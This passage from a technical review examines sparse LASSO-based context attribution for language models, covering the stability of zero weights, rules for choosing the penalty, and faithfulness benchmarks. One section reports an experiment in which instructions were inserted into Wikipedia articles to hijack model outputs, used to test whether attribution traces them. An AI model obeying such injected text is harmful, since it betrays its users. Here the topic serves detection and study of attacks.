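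ProxySPEX needs fewer runs than SPEX because it relies on a hierarchy, in which the smaller parts of an important combination of sources usually matter too. In tests on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one source from an important combination left another important combination more than 80% of the time. The lamp example is an exception. Neither sentence has an average effect of its own, so a tree that splits on one sentence at a time gains nothing by starting with either. In the paper's simulations, the trees did worse on functions without a hierarchy. SPEX doesn't need a hierarchy, so it is the better choice for such pairs if we can do the extra runs.

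Neither method handles a fact with many copies well. SPEX writes the response as a sum of terms, one for each combination of sentences, and a term changes sign whenever one of its sentences switches between kept and removed. For c = 5, a fact with two copies needs three such terms, each of size 1.25, while a fact with eight copies needs 255 terms of size 0.02. A sum of 255 equally small terms is not sparse, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. Grouping the copies takes less computation and is more reliable.

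### Effects spread over many sources

If hundreds of sources each contribute a little, any short list of them misrepresents the model. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, found a clear case in time series, where each source is a measurement at one moment. They trained classifiers on artificial series, some containing a short distinctive shape and others a wave that ran through the whole series. A classifier has to draw on many moments at once to recognise the wave.

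The researchers explained each classifier twice, once in terms of time and once in terms of frequency. A wave with a single frequency spans the whole series, and a brief spike contains many frequencies. A mathematical result called the uncertainty principle limits how concentrated a signal can be in both time and frequency, so two very sparse explanations can't be describing the same feature. In series that contained only the wave, LIME's pair of explanations broke this limit in 64% to 100% of cases, depending on the classifier and the class. The other six methods, none of which imposes sparsity, broke it in at most 36% of cases, so much of the sparsity in LIME's explanations came from LIME itself.

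They then ran LIME 100 times on the same series with different random seeds and combined the results. A single run had highlighted a few scattered moments, which they call very misleading, but the combined map showed the entire wave. This is only one artificial example, but the reason combining runs works is general. Each run selects a different part of the spread-out signal, so together they capture more of it.

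Rezaei and colleagues attribute the zero weights to LIME's cap on the number of features, but they used Captum's version, which fits LASSO without such a cap. If they kept its default of 25 ablations, that number alone would have limited LASSO to 24 non-zero weights, leaving at least 476 of 500 moments at zero. In that case more ablations would help, and combining them in one fit would be better than averaging many sparse explanations. For a 98-sentence article and σ = 1, OLS on all 3,200 ablations from a hundred runs of 32 would estimate every weight to within about 0.04, with no shrinkage. Averaging also can't recover an effect that the penalty removes in every run.

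Language may have the same problem at the level of words. ContextCite had lower linear datamodeling scores for words on DROP than for sentences on other datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggested that this was because a statement may depend on many words and because words depend more strongly on one another than sentences do. A word's weight therefore depends on whether the model can infer it from the surrounding text, including the question. One of their examples may illustrate this. Llama-3-8B correctly states that nobody scored in the third quarter of a football game. "Scoreless" has the highest weight, 14.1, but "third" is not among the top eight words. The question already mentions the third quarter, so the model may not need the word in the article.

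### What deletion does to the text

Some zeros are wrong because deleting one sentence can change the meaning of another. In the earlier example of Charlie, who sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence that names him makes "he" refer to someone else. If the original answer names Charlie as the visitor, the sentence about the visits then supports a different answer. If that sentence makes the original answer more likely in half of the masks and equally less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero.

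ContextCite's set-up for Hotpot QA partly avoids this. The context consists of short documents, and ContextCite keeps a document's title whenever the mask keeps any of its sentences. The sentence with the release date of Steven Wilson's album begins with "It", but the title still identifies the album. Elsewhere, analysts could use paragraphs as sources, or replace pronouns with names before drawing any masks, though the edited text might change the model's answer slightly.

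Some statements follow from an earlier part of the answer, such as an age of 34 worked out from a birth year of 1990. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the article's influence on these statements indirect, and their current implementation doesn't find it. A user can get around this by selecting both statements together, because the log-probability of the pair is the sum of two parts, and the part for the birth year depends on the article.

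Knowing in advance which statements will cause this trouble would also help. The annotation instructions in *CiteEval* (2025) sort the sentences of an answer into those that restate the question, those that the retrieved passages support, those that follow only from earlier sentences of the answer, and those that rest on the model's own knowledge. When the weights for a sentence of the third kind are all zero, the user should trace the earlier sentences instead.

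Replacing LASSO would fix neither problem, because ridge regression, OLS and SPEX use the same ablations. If the probability of "34 years old" never changes across those ablations, each method will estimate that no source has an effect.

### Correct zeros that surprise

When a supporting sentence gets zero weight because the model already knew the fact, the zero is correct for a contributive method, although Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may find it unintuitive. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether a method's scores can show that the model answered from memory. It used claims known to come from either the context or the model's memory, and measured how often the scores put the two kinds in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. ContextCite with 64 ablations did no better than chance on Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 0.507 with an interval from 0.413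 to 0.605.

According to the paper, the model can often get the same value from other passages or from its memory, in which case deletion has little effect regardless of where the claim came from. Across six models, leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.541 to 0.667, and scores for deleting the whole context ranged from 0.619 to 0.751. Deleting the whole context removes every copy of a repeated fact, which may be why it did better, but it doesn't affect the model's memory.

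To control what the models knew, Trinh and colleagues trained them further on one set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them contexts that mixed passages from those documents with passages based on documents the models had never seen. Scores from ContextCite and the three other methods tested did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of passage. Training a model on the material also changed the rankings. For Llama-3-8B, the overlap between the rankings before and after training was 0.42 for ContextCite and 0.36 to 0.43 for the others, where 1 means identical.

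They treat that change as a fault because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has already learned its content. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure support, but a contributive score should fall if the model depends less on the passage, as it may once it has learned the fact stated there. Some of the disagreement may also come from the random masks, which differ between the two fits. Even a better penalty wouldn't give weight to a sentence that doesn't affect the answer, so a user who wants to check the answer needs a separate search for supporting sentences.

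## How stable are the zeros, and how should the penalty be chosen?

With a suitable penalty, the two sentences about the lamp would get zero weight in nearly every run, because their average effects are zero. Other zeros depend on which masks the explainer drew. If we explain the same answer again with new masks, a sentence that had nonzero weight the first time can get zero weight, even though the document and the model are the same.

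### Sentences near the threshold

LASSO gives a sentence zero weight when the covariance between its mask column and the residuals is at most α. With 32 ablations and residuals of around 1 log-odds, each ablation contributes about 0.5 × 1/32, or 0.016, to that covariance. If α is 0.27, which gives nearly all irrelevant sentences zero weight when σ = 1, then a sentence with a covariance of 0.26 gets zero weight. Replacing one ablation can change the covariance by up to about 0.03, which is enough to make the weight non-zero.

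A new run replaces all 32. The OLS weight then has a sampling error of 0.35, and LASSO sets it to zero if it falls below the detection limit of 1.07. Ignoring the signal that shrinkage leaves in the residuals, this gives the following chances:

| True weight | Non-zero in a given run | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10% |
| 1.07 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 69% | 42% |
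| 2 | 99.6% | 1% |

With 256 ablations, the limit falls to 0.38. The sentence with a true weight of 1.25 then appears in almost every run, but one with a true weight of 0.38 appears in only half of them.

Refitting makes the instability more visible. Under plain LASSO, a sentence that just passes the threshold gets a weight close to zero, so including it barely changes the explanation. With a refit, the sentence's weight jumps from 0 to about 1.07.

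When the user fixes the number of sentences in advance, as in LIME, their ranking by estimated weight decides which ones appear. Suppose two sentences with true weights of 1.0 and 0.9 are candidates for the last place. With 32 ablations, the difference between their estimates has a sampling error of 0.5, so the stronger one is chosen only about 58% of the time.

It is harder to determine which of two sentences should get the weight when their mask columns are correlated, because only ablations that keep one sentence and remove the other help separate their effects. If independent coin tosses decide which sentences to keep, about 16 of 32 ablations do this. With a correlation of 0.9, only one or two would.

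### The irrepresentable condition

Correlated columns can also make LASSO pick a wrong variable in every run. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this happens. Take an irrelevant sentence and use OLS to predict its mask column from the columns of the relevant sentences. Reverse the sign of each coefficient that belongs to a sentence with a negative weight, then add up the coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1, and this must hold for every irrelevant sentence. In symbols,

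$$\big|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\operatorname{sign}(w_1)\,\big| < 1,$$

where C₁₁ contains the covariances among the relevant columns, C₂₁ those between irrelevant and relevant columns, and w₁ the relevant weights. Zhao and Yu call this the irrepresentable condition. If it holds with some margin, LASSO with a suitable penalty finds exactly the right variables as the data grow. If a total exceeds 1, no penalty does so reliably, however much data there is.

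Their smallest example has two relevant variables and an irrelevant one, which equals ⅔ of the first plus ⅔ of the second plus noise. When the true weights are 2 and 3, the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, LASSO picked the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it. A weight of 1 on that variable gives similar predictions to a weight of ⅔ on each of the others, but the penalty is α instead of 4α/3. When the true weights are −2 and 3, the total is zero, and LASSO can correctly leave the third variable out.

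The condition protects only against false positives. *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) notes that avoiding false zeros also requires every relevant effect to exceed some minimum size.

Independent masks satisfy the condition when there are enough of them, but chance correlations can break it in a small sample. Zhao and Yu prove that the condition holds if every correlation stays clearly below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the number of relevant variables. That limit is 0.33 for two relevant sentences and 0.11 for five. With 98 sentences and only 32 masks, some chance correlations will almost certainly exceed both limits.

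That limit covers the worst case, and the condition itself fails less often. If we treat the columns as Gaussian, then with 32 ablations and three relevant sentences, at least one irrelevant sentence out of 98 violates the condition in roughly a quarter of explanations. With five relevant sentences, this rises to about 80%, but doubling the ablations to 64 lowers it to about 10%.

Zhao and Yu also drew random covariance matrices for 32 variables, with as much chance correlation as 32 independent observations would produce. The condition held for 83.1% of the matrices with four relevant variables, but for only 22.3% with eight. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) attributes LASSO's tendency to select many false positives to how restrictive the condition is. In a document, the false positives are irrelevant sentences, and they would also change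 between runs because each new set of masks creates different chance correlations.

### How much do explanations change in practice?

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) used LIME to explain a single prediction 100 times. The prediction came from a random forest that classified breast tumours from 30 features. Each explanation fitted LASSO to 1,000 ablations to select five features, but only three features appeared consistently.

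The instability was worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 measurements, or 600 features. Zhou and colleagues compared the top-five lists from 20 runs by dividing the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. This ratio averaged 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists that share two features would score 0.25.

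Their method, S-LIME, adds ablations until the order of selection is likely to repeat. At each step, LASSO is about to admit the feature with the largest covariance, ĉ₁, ahead of the runner-up, ĉ₂. S-LIME accepts the choice only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z\,\sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{n}}.$$

Here s² is the variance, across ablations, of the difference between the two features' contributions to their covariances. The factor of 2 allows for noise in both the current run and a future one, and z is 1.64 for a 5% significance level. If the gap is too small to pass the test, S-LIME calculates how many ablations it would need and starts again with that many. For example, if 1,000 ablations give a z of 0.8, it would need about 4,200. Since two equally important features would never pass the test, the user also sets a maximum number of ablations.

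On the sepsis model, S-LIME raised the two averages from 0.26 and 0.18 to 1.0 and 0.78. But it could use up to 100,000 ablations, compared with LIME's 1,000, and the experiment doesn't show how LIME would do with the same number. This approach would take too much compute for a language model. Separating true weights of 1.0 and 0.9 this way takes about 4,300 runs when σ = 1.

Existing theory doesn't give a practical number of ablations either. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's weights converge as the number of ablations grows, but the number it proves sufficient grows with the seventh power of the number of sources. For 98 sources, that power is about 10^14. The bound in *GLIME* (2023) contains a factor of 2^(4d), where d is the number of sources. Both bounds are for fits without LASSO, and far fewer ablations may be enough in practice.

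More recently, Patel (2026) measured how much of an apparent change in an explanation is sampling noise, in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest on 1994 US census data to predict from 12 features whether a person earned more than $50,000, then kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. The six conditions used three, five or ten bands, either equally wide or with about equal numbers of people. Patel explained the same 120 predictions in every condition, using Kernel SHAP with three random seeds and LIME with five.

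Patel also measured a noise floor for each method, which is how much the weight for age changed when only the seed changed. With Kernel SHAP, banding age changed the weight by more than the floor in all six conditions, by a median factor of between 2.4 and 59. With LIME, it did so in only two conditions, both with three age bands. Of the other four LIME changes, one was indistinguishable from the floor and three were smaller. A change below the floor could still be real, but someone comparing two LIME runs with different seeds could not have detected it. The original and banded explanations shared a seed, while the floor compared different seeds.

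Patel turned off SHAP's feature selection and had LIME return all 12 features, so the experiment measured changes in the weights rather than changes in which weights were zero. It also used 5,000 ablations per LIME explanation. With 32 ablations and the same σ, the sampling error is about 12 times as large, and with LASSO's threshold, some of that error makes sentences appear in or disappear from the explanation.

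A noise floor would be just as useful for language models. Trinh and colleagues found that ContextCite's rankings changed after further training, and a noise floor could show how much of that change came from new masks alone. Using the same masks before and after the training would remove part of that noise.

### Rules for setting the penalty

The number of irrelevant sentences that get nonzero weight depends on how we choose α. The table compares rules for choosing it, using the earlier example of 98 sentences, of which two have true weights of 2 and 1.25, with σ = 1 and 256 ablations. None of the rules needs extra runs of the model. The counts are approximate, and we calculated them as if the mask columns were uncorrelated.

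| Rule | Threshold in log-odds | Irrelevant sentences with non-zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed α of 0.01 | 0.04 | more than 70 |
| AIC, with refit | 0.18 | 15 |
| Cross-validation, lowest error | 0.21 | 8 |
| Ten sentences | 0.22 | 8 |
| BIC, with refit | 0.29 | 2 |
| α calculated from σ | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| Cross-validation, one-standard-error rule | 0.50 | almost none |

A fixed α does not adjust for σ or the number of ablations, and a fixed number of sentences does not adjust for how many are relevant. AIC includes a sentence if its estimate exceeds √2, or 1.4, sampling errors. BIC's threshold is √(ln n), which is 2.4 sampling errors for 256 ablations. Neither threshold depends on the number of candidate sentences. With 98 candidates, giving nearly all the irrelevant ones zero weight requires a threshold of about 3 sampling errors. When there are fewer ablations than sentences, both criteria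 also need a separate estimate of σ, because a surrogate with enough weights fits the data perfectly.

Cross-validation divides the ablations into groups, fits the surrogate to all but one group, and measures its error on the group left out. It repeats this for each group and each candidate α, then chooses the α with the lowest average error. That α is usually too small to remove the irrelevant sentences, because LASSO also shrinks every relevant weight by 4α, which adds 4α² per relevant sentence to the prediction error. Lowering α reduces this error and lets in some irrelevant sentences, but their weights are so small that they add little error.

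In the example, the prediction error is about 1.04 at its lowest and 1.08 at the α that gives nearly all irrelevant sentences zero weight. Such a small difference is hard to measure with cross-validation, so the one-standard-error rule takes the largest α whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. This leaves fewer irrelevant sentences in the explanation, but sentences with effects below about 0.5 are likely to get zero weight too.

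*Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) reaches a similar conclusion about prediction and suggests using LASSO as a filter, then choosing among the variables it keeps in a second step. *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012) recommends dropping small weights and refitting, which often improves the selection under weaker conditions than the irrepresentable condition. Cross-validating the refit instead of the LASSO fit also helps, because a larger α no longer shrinks the relevant weights.

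When many variables are relevant, there may be no α at which LASSO selects all of them and nothing else. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent variables, 200 of which had strong effects. On average, LASSO found only about 32 of the 200 before it selected an irrelevant variable. By the time it had found all 200, 15% of its selections were irrelevant. Ranking the variables by their OLS weights would have put all 200 first.

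Su and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the signal that shrinkage leaves in the residuals. They prove that the trade-off holds for any α chosen from the data, even without noise in the observations, if the share of variables that are relevant stays constant as the problem grows. Very sparse problems are easier. With 18 relevant variables out of 1,000, 250 observations and no noise, 75% of trials had an α that selected exactly the relevant variables. LASSO therefore works better when an answer depends on two sentences than when it depends on 20.

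### Counting how often a sentence appears

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed fitting the surrogate many times and keeping only the variables that it selects often. Each fit uses a random half of the observations. As *High-dimensional regression in practice* (2018) describes the method, the user chooses a cutoff π and keeps every variable whose selection frequency exceeds it at any of the penalties tried. If the fits select q of the d sentences on average, the expected number of false selections V satisfies

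$$\mathbb{E}[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,d}.$$

For 100 sentences, q = 5 and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.31. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough to include all the relevant variables, but doubling q to 10 raises the bound to 1.25.

The bound assumes that irrelevant sentences are interchangeable and that LASSO does better than random guessing. Shah and Samworth's version, in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), needs neither assumption. It limits how many sentences make the final list even though a single fit would rarely select them, so it addresses the stability of the selection but not whether the selected sentences are truly relevant. A sentence can also get zero weight consistently for a bad reason, as in the lamp example.

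Stability selection can reuse ablations that the model has already run, so the extra fits require no new model calls. But each fit uses only half of the ablations. With 32 ablations, that is 16 per fit, and by Wainwright's formula, LASSO needs 22 to find two relevant sentences among 98. The user therefore needs at least twice as many ablations as for a single fit.

### Adding columns that cannot matter

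Knockoffs are artificial variables that have no effect by construction. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, used them to find the training examples behind a prediction. They trained many models on random subsets of the data and fitted LASSO to the results. Each training example had two columns. The first recorded whether each subset included the example. The second, its knockoff, was drawn at random in the same way but was not used to choose the subsets. When an independent coin toss determines whether each sentence is included, a knockoff is another column of coin tosses.

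An example's score W is its own weight minus its knockoff's, with negative weights counted as zero. Irrelevant examples are equally likely to have positive and negative scores, so the number of strongly negative scores indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. Lin and colleagues chose the smallest cutoff t for which

$$\frac{\#\{i : W_i \le -t\}}{\#\{i : W_i \ge t\}} \le q,$$

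where q is now the tolerated share of false selections. The guarantee is slightly weaker than that, because it divides the false selections by the total number of selections plus 1/q. With q = 0.1 and three relevant sentences, one or two false ones would still be acceptable. A stricter version of the method controls the exact share, but it would usually return nothing here, since it needs at least ten selections when q = 0.1.

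Lin and colleagues tested the method by planting corrupted examples in the training data. Between 95% and 100% of the examples it selected were corrupted, and it found between 54% and 100% of the planted ones. In the hardest case, it missed almost half of 50 corrupted images among 50,000, even with about 12,500 trained models. Selection by this method is therefore much stronger evidence that an example matters than a zero is that it doesn't.

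Knockoffs need no extra model calls in principle, but they double the number of columns. With three relevant sentences among 98, this raises the number of ablations given by Wainwright's formula from 32 to 36.

### Confidence intervals after selection

An ordinary significance test is misleading if it uses the same ablations that selected the sentence. Among 96 irrelevant sentences, the chance that at least one passes a test at the 1% level is about 62%, and LASSO tends to select those that pass. In 2016, Lee and colleagues published a correction for LASSO that calculates how the estimate would vary among data sets that lead to the same selection. It needs no further ablations but assumes normally distributed noise, and its confidence intervals can be very wide for a sentence that barely passed the selection threshold.

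A simpler method is to select the sentences with one set of ablations and refit their weights on another. The refit's ordinary confidence intervals are then approximately valid. Because the coin tosses that decide which sentences to ablate are independent, each refitted weight estimates the sentence's true average effect, whichever other sentences the first fit left out.

Fresh ablations can also show how large an effect a zero-weight sentence might have. After accounting for the selected sentences, we can compare the average residual with the zero-weight sentence present and with it absent. With 128 fresh ablations and σ = 1, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 0.35 log-odds in each direction. The intervals must extend about 0.6 to cover all the zero-weight sentences in a 98-sentence article at once.

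Held-out ablations also test the surrogate as a whole, although random ones may miss the effect of a fact that many sentences repeat. Deleting all the zero-weight sentences together is another test, and it takes only one run. If the logit differs from the surrogate's prediction by much more than the usual error, some of those sentences probably matter, but the run doesn't show which.

To test one sentence, we can repeat existing ablations with only that sentence's mask entry reversed. The difference within each pair of runs directly measures the sentence's effect, and any misfit that doesn't involve the sentence cancels. Each pair requires one new run.

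### A procedure for 100 sentences

The following procedure takes 323 model runs for a 100-sentence document, about ten times as many as ContextCite used for the Antarctica answer.

1. Group sentences that state the same fact into one source. Run the complete document, the empty document and 320 random masks, and record undivided logits. Set 64 of the random ablations aside.
2. Use cross-validation on the other 256 to choose a surrogate with a refit, and estimate σ from its errors.
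3. Fit LASSO to 100 random halves of the 256 ablations, with α = 0.13σ on raw masks. This is the value that silences nearly all irrelevant sentences when n = 128. Count how often each sentence gets a non-zero weight.
4. List the sentences selected in at least 90% of the fits. Treat those selected in at most 10% as having no detectable effect, and mark the rest as unresolved. When σ = 1, sentences with effects between about 0.3 and 0.8 log-odds will often be unresolved.
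5. Refit the listed sentences on the 64 unused ablations to get confidence intervals, which extend about 0.5 log-odds in each direction when σ = 1. Check how well the surrogate from step 2 predicts these ablations and the logits of the complete and empty documents.
6. Delete all the sentences without a detectable effect in one final run. If the logit changes much more than the surrogate predicts, look for repeated facts or sentences that work together.

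If a decision depends on one particular sentence, a user can test that sentence by reversing its entry in 32 existing masks, which takes 32 more runs. A user limited to 32 runs in total can still report sentences with weights well above 1 log-odds if σ is about 1, but should mark all the others as unresolved.

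## Are sparse explanations more faithful when tested?

A sentence can get zero weight in every run and still matter, so stable zeros aren't necessarily right. To test them, we have to remove sentences and compare the model's output with the explanation's prediction. Researchers have tested several sparse methods this way, mostly with good results, but many of the tests depend only on how well a method ranks the top few sentences.

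### What the measures can detect

The top-k log-probability drop doesn't depend on scores below the cut, so zeros affect it only when LASSO gives fewer than k sentences a positive weight. In the Askin answer, only two sentences had positive weights, so a test with k = 5 would have to choose the other three from the sentences tied at zero. A dense fit would rank those sentences, and even a noisy ranking should do at least as well as an arbitrary choice.

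The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses every weight, so it falls when LASSO drops many real effects. Suppose two sentences have true weights of 2 and 1.25, the other 96 have weights of 0.2 or −0.2, and the misfit σ is 1. On fresh masks, predictions from the true weights would have a correlation of about 0.84 with the model's logits. If we set the 96 small weights to zero, the correlation falls to 0.64. (The LDS is a rank correlation, so its values would differ slightly.)

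A single wrong zero is much harder to detect. If only one other sentence mattered, with a weight of 0.5, setting its weight to zero would lower the correlation from 0.77 to 0.75. Shrinkage has even less effect. Subtracting 0.38 from both large weights, as LASSO would with 256 ablations and a suitable penalty, changes the correlation by less than 0.01. If every weight is zero, all the predictions are equal and the LDS is undefined, so a benchmark needs a rule for answers where this happens.

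Measures of concentration can't show whether the right sentences got zero weight, because they improve no matter which sentences get it. Entropy, for example, treats each sentence's share of the total absolute weight as a probability, and is low when a few sentences have most of the weight. In the six-sentence document, LASSO with α = 0.05 lowers the entropy from 1.42 bits to 0.93. It also raises the Gini index from 0.64 to 0.72. This index is 0 when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one sentence out of many has all the weight. An explanation that put all its weight on one randomly chosen sentence would do better on both measures, with an entropy of 0 and a Gini index of 0.83.

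### ContextCite's benchmarks

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite in 2024 on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They used up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, Hotpot QA and CNN DailyMail. They split every response into sentences, attributed each sentence separately, and averaged the LDS and the top-k drops for k = 1, 3 and 5.

The ContextCite paper compared its method with leave-one-out and three other methods. The attention baseline adds up the model's attention to a source's tokens, averaged over all layers and attention heads. The gradient baseline measures how sensitive the answer's log-probability is to small changes in the numbers that represent those tokens. The last method scores each source by how similar its meaning is to the statement's.

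With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed all four methods across the datasets and models, and using up to 256 could improve its results further. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite also did well in additional tests with Mistral-7B and MS MARCO, and in a smaller test with Llama-3-70B, the largest model in the study.

ContextCite can beat leave-one-out only for k > 1, for example when a fact appears twice. Leave-one-out needs 166 runs for a TyDi QA article of average length, about five times as many as ContextCite with 32 ablations.

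These results are good evidence for fitting a surrogate to random ablations, but weaker evidence for LASSO. Three of the four baselines don't remove any text, although both measures test the effect of removing it. None of the four fits a dense surrogate to ContextCite's ablations. The improvement with more ablations doesn't show whether LASSO helps either, because going from 32 ablations to 256 reduces the sampling error and also raises the maximum number of non-zero weights from 31 to 255.

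### The comparison with Kernel SHAP

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared ContextCite with the Kernel SHAP estimator in the `shap` package. ContextCite consistently found sources with more influence on the answer, especially when there were few ablations.

The paper describes both estimators as using LASSO, so the comparison is not between a sparse method and a non-sparse one. According to the paper, they differ in how they weight the masks. The `shap` package also refits the selected features under the sum rule. If the researchers left its settings at the default of the time, it used AIC rather than a fixed α to choose how many features to keep.

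The masks seem the most likely reason for the result. Kernel SHAP favours masks that keep only a few sentences or nearly all of them. A mask that keeps or removes a single sentence gives information mainly about that sentence, while a mask that keeps half of the article gives some information about all of them. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the masks from the other differences. It also measured only the top-k drop, so it didn't test the zeros lower in the ranking.

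Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) also extended LIME and SHAP to generated text in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. Their framework, MExGen, can use different attribution algorithms and works from large pieces of the input down to smaller ones. They ran automated and human evaluations on summarisation and question answering, and concluded that MExGen can provide more locally faithful explanations.

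MExGen focuses on algorithms whose number of model runs grows linearly with the number of pieces. With slightly more runs than pieces, even OLS can estimate every weight, so such a method may not need LASSO to make up for having too few ablations. MExGen also starts with large pieces, which keeps the number of weights small.

### Putting short lists to use

If ContextCite finds the sentences that matter, a short list of them should be useful in place of the full document. To test this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions each from Hotpot QA and Natural Questions, and ran ContextCite with 256 ablations per answer.

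In the first test, they gave the model its own answer and the top k sources, and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's probability of replying "yes" was the score. They evaluated this score by its AUC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. On both datasets, the AUC was substantially higher with the top k sources than with the full context.

In the second test, the model answered the question again using only the top k sources, with k between 2 and 16 for Hotpot QA and between 8 and 128 for Natural Questions. The answers improved on both datasets in F1 score, which here is based on their overlap with the reference answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain that a shorter context helps if distracting text made the model misread the right sentences after finding them the first time, but not if the model relied on the wrong sentences.

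Neither test depends on which sentences have a weight of exactly zero, because k sets the length of the list. For Hotpot QA, the researchers gave the model every document containing a top-k sentence, so it could also see sentences with zero or negative weights. Natural Questions articles average 103 sentences, so a list of 128 would include all of an average article. To test the zero weights, we could give the model only the sentences with non-zero weights and check whether the original answer stays about as probable.

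In a third experiment, the researchers knew which text ContextCite should identify. They inserted instructions into Wikipedia articles and other texts to change the model's output, then checked whether ContextCite ranked the inserted text first. For two of the three types of attack, they kept only the attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Type of attack | Cases | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Written by hand | 20 | 90% |
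| Phi-3-mini | Found by optimisation | 22 | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Found by optimisation | 91 | 99% |

In one of the failures, ContextCite's top-ranked sentence was instead about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The researchers found that Phi-3-mini refused to discuss this sentence even without the attack, so the ranking may have been right.

*TracLLM* (2025) also traces an output to the texts in a long context that are responsible for it, for example to investigate an attack. LASSO most easily identifies a single sentence with a very large effect, but a dense surrogate would probably rank that sentence first too.

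### Methods that don't fit a surrogate to each answer

In their 2025 paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced AT2, which uses ablations only for training. A language model has many attention heads, and some are more useful than others for finding the text that influenced an answer. AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head h in each layer ℓ and scores source i by

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

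where a(i) is the attention that the head pays to the source. The coefficients are the same for every document. To learn them, the researchers ran 32 ablations on each of 2,000 examples, or 64,000 runs. Scoring the sources for a new answer then takes less than half as long as one run of the model.

AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite-style LASSO surrogates that used many ablations, as measured by the top-5 drop and the LDS. The tests used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four datasets. The result was the same for tracing the answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to its intermediate thoughts. In a separate test on 4,000 Hotpot QA examples, shortening the context with AT2 improved answers more than shortening it with a surrogate based on 32 ablations.

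AT2's scores are almost never exactly zero, because each is a weighted sum over hundreds of attention heads. A dense method can therefore match LASSO surrogates on both measures. But AT2 learns from the 64,000 training runs, so it doesn't have to estimate a separate weight for each source from a few runs, which is the problem LASSO is meant to solve. AT2's training also maximises the correlation between its predictions and the model's logits, which is close to what the LDS measures, while LASSO minimises squared error.

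Training AT2 takes as much compute as explaining 2,000 answers with 32 ablations each, or 250 answers with 256 each. That is worthwhile for a service that explains many answers from one model, but not for someone who wants to explain a few.

*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) describes ARC-JSD, which needs neither a surrogate nor additional training. It computes the model's probabilities for the same response with the full context and again with a sentence removed, then measures the difference using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so almost every sentence would get a score slightly above zero. It is also never negative, so a score doesn't show whether a sentence made the answer more or less probable.

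Testing each of the 98 sentences in the Antarctica article this way would take 99 runs, including one with the complete article. Like leave-one-out, this method would give low scores to repeated facts.

### Cross-validated LASSO on short prompts

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, compared their new method against a baseline version of LIME that removes whole sentences and chooses the LASSO penalty by five-fold cross-validation. Their method is for models that return only text. They first train a surrogate to judge how well the sentences of a prompt and a response fit together, then use it to train a small network that selects the influential sentences.

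For the main test, models wrote short biographies from lists of facts, with one fact per sentence. The prompts in the study averaged about 15 sentences. For each explanation, the researchers kept only the sentences with positive scores, ran the model again, and measured how much of the original statement remained. They then repeated the test with only the other sentences. The faithfulness gap is the first result minus the second.

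The table gives the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B on three measures. Entailment uses another model to test whether the new text implies the original statement. Similarity is a numerical score of how close the two are in meaning, and log-likelihood measures how probable the original statement still is.

| Method | Entailment | Similarity | Log-likelihood | Model runs per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME with LASSO | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 | 1,000 |
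| Trained network | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0, after 20,000 for training |
| Word matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 | 0 |
| Random scores | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 | 0 |

LIME did better than the trained network on all three measures. Word matching, which looks for facts that share words with the statement, scored far higher than both on log-likelihood but lower than both on entailment. Rezaee and colleagues prefer entailment because it allows for paraphrases, but their version leaves out the case where the new text neither implies nor contradicts the statement. Text that doesn't mention the fact can therefore still get a substantial score, which may partly explain why scores stayed high after the selected sentences were removed.

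This test depends on the zeros more directly than the top-k drop does, because it separates sentences with positive scores from the rest. If a needed sentence is wrongly given zero weight, it is missing from the first run and present in the second, and both reduce the gap. But the test hardly penalises an explanation for including irrelevant sentences. On the log-likelihood measure, which is 1 for the full prompt and 0 for an empty one, an explanation that selected the whole prompt would get a gap of 1, the highest possible. A fair comparison would have every method keep the same number of sentences.

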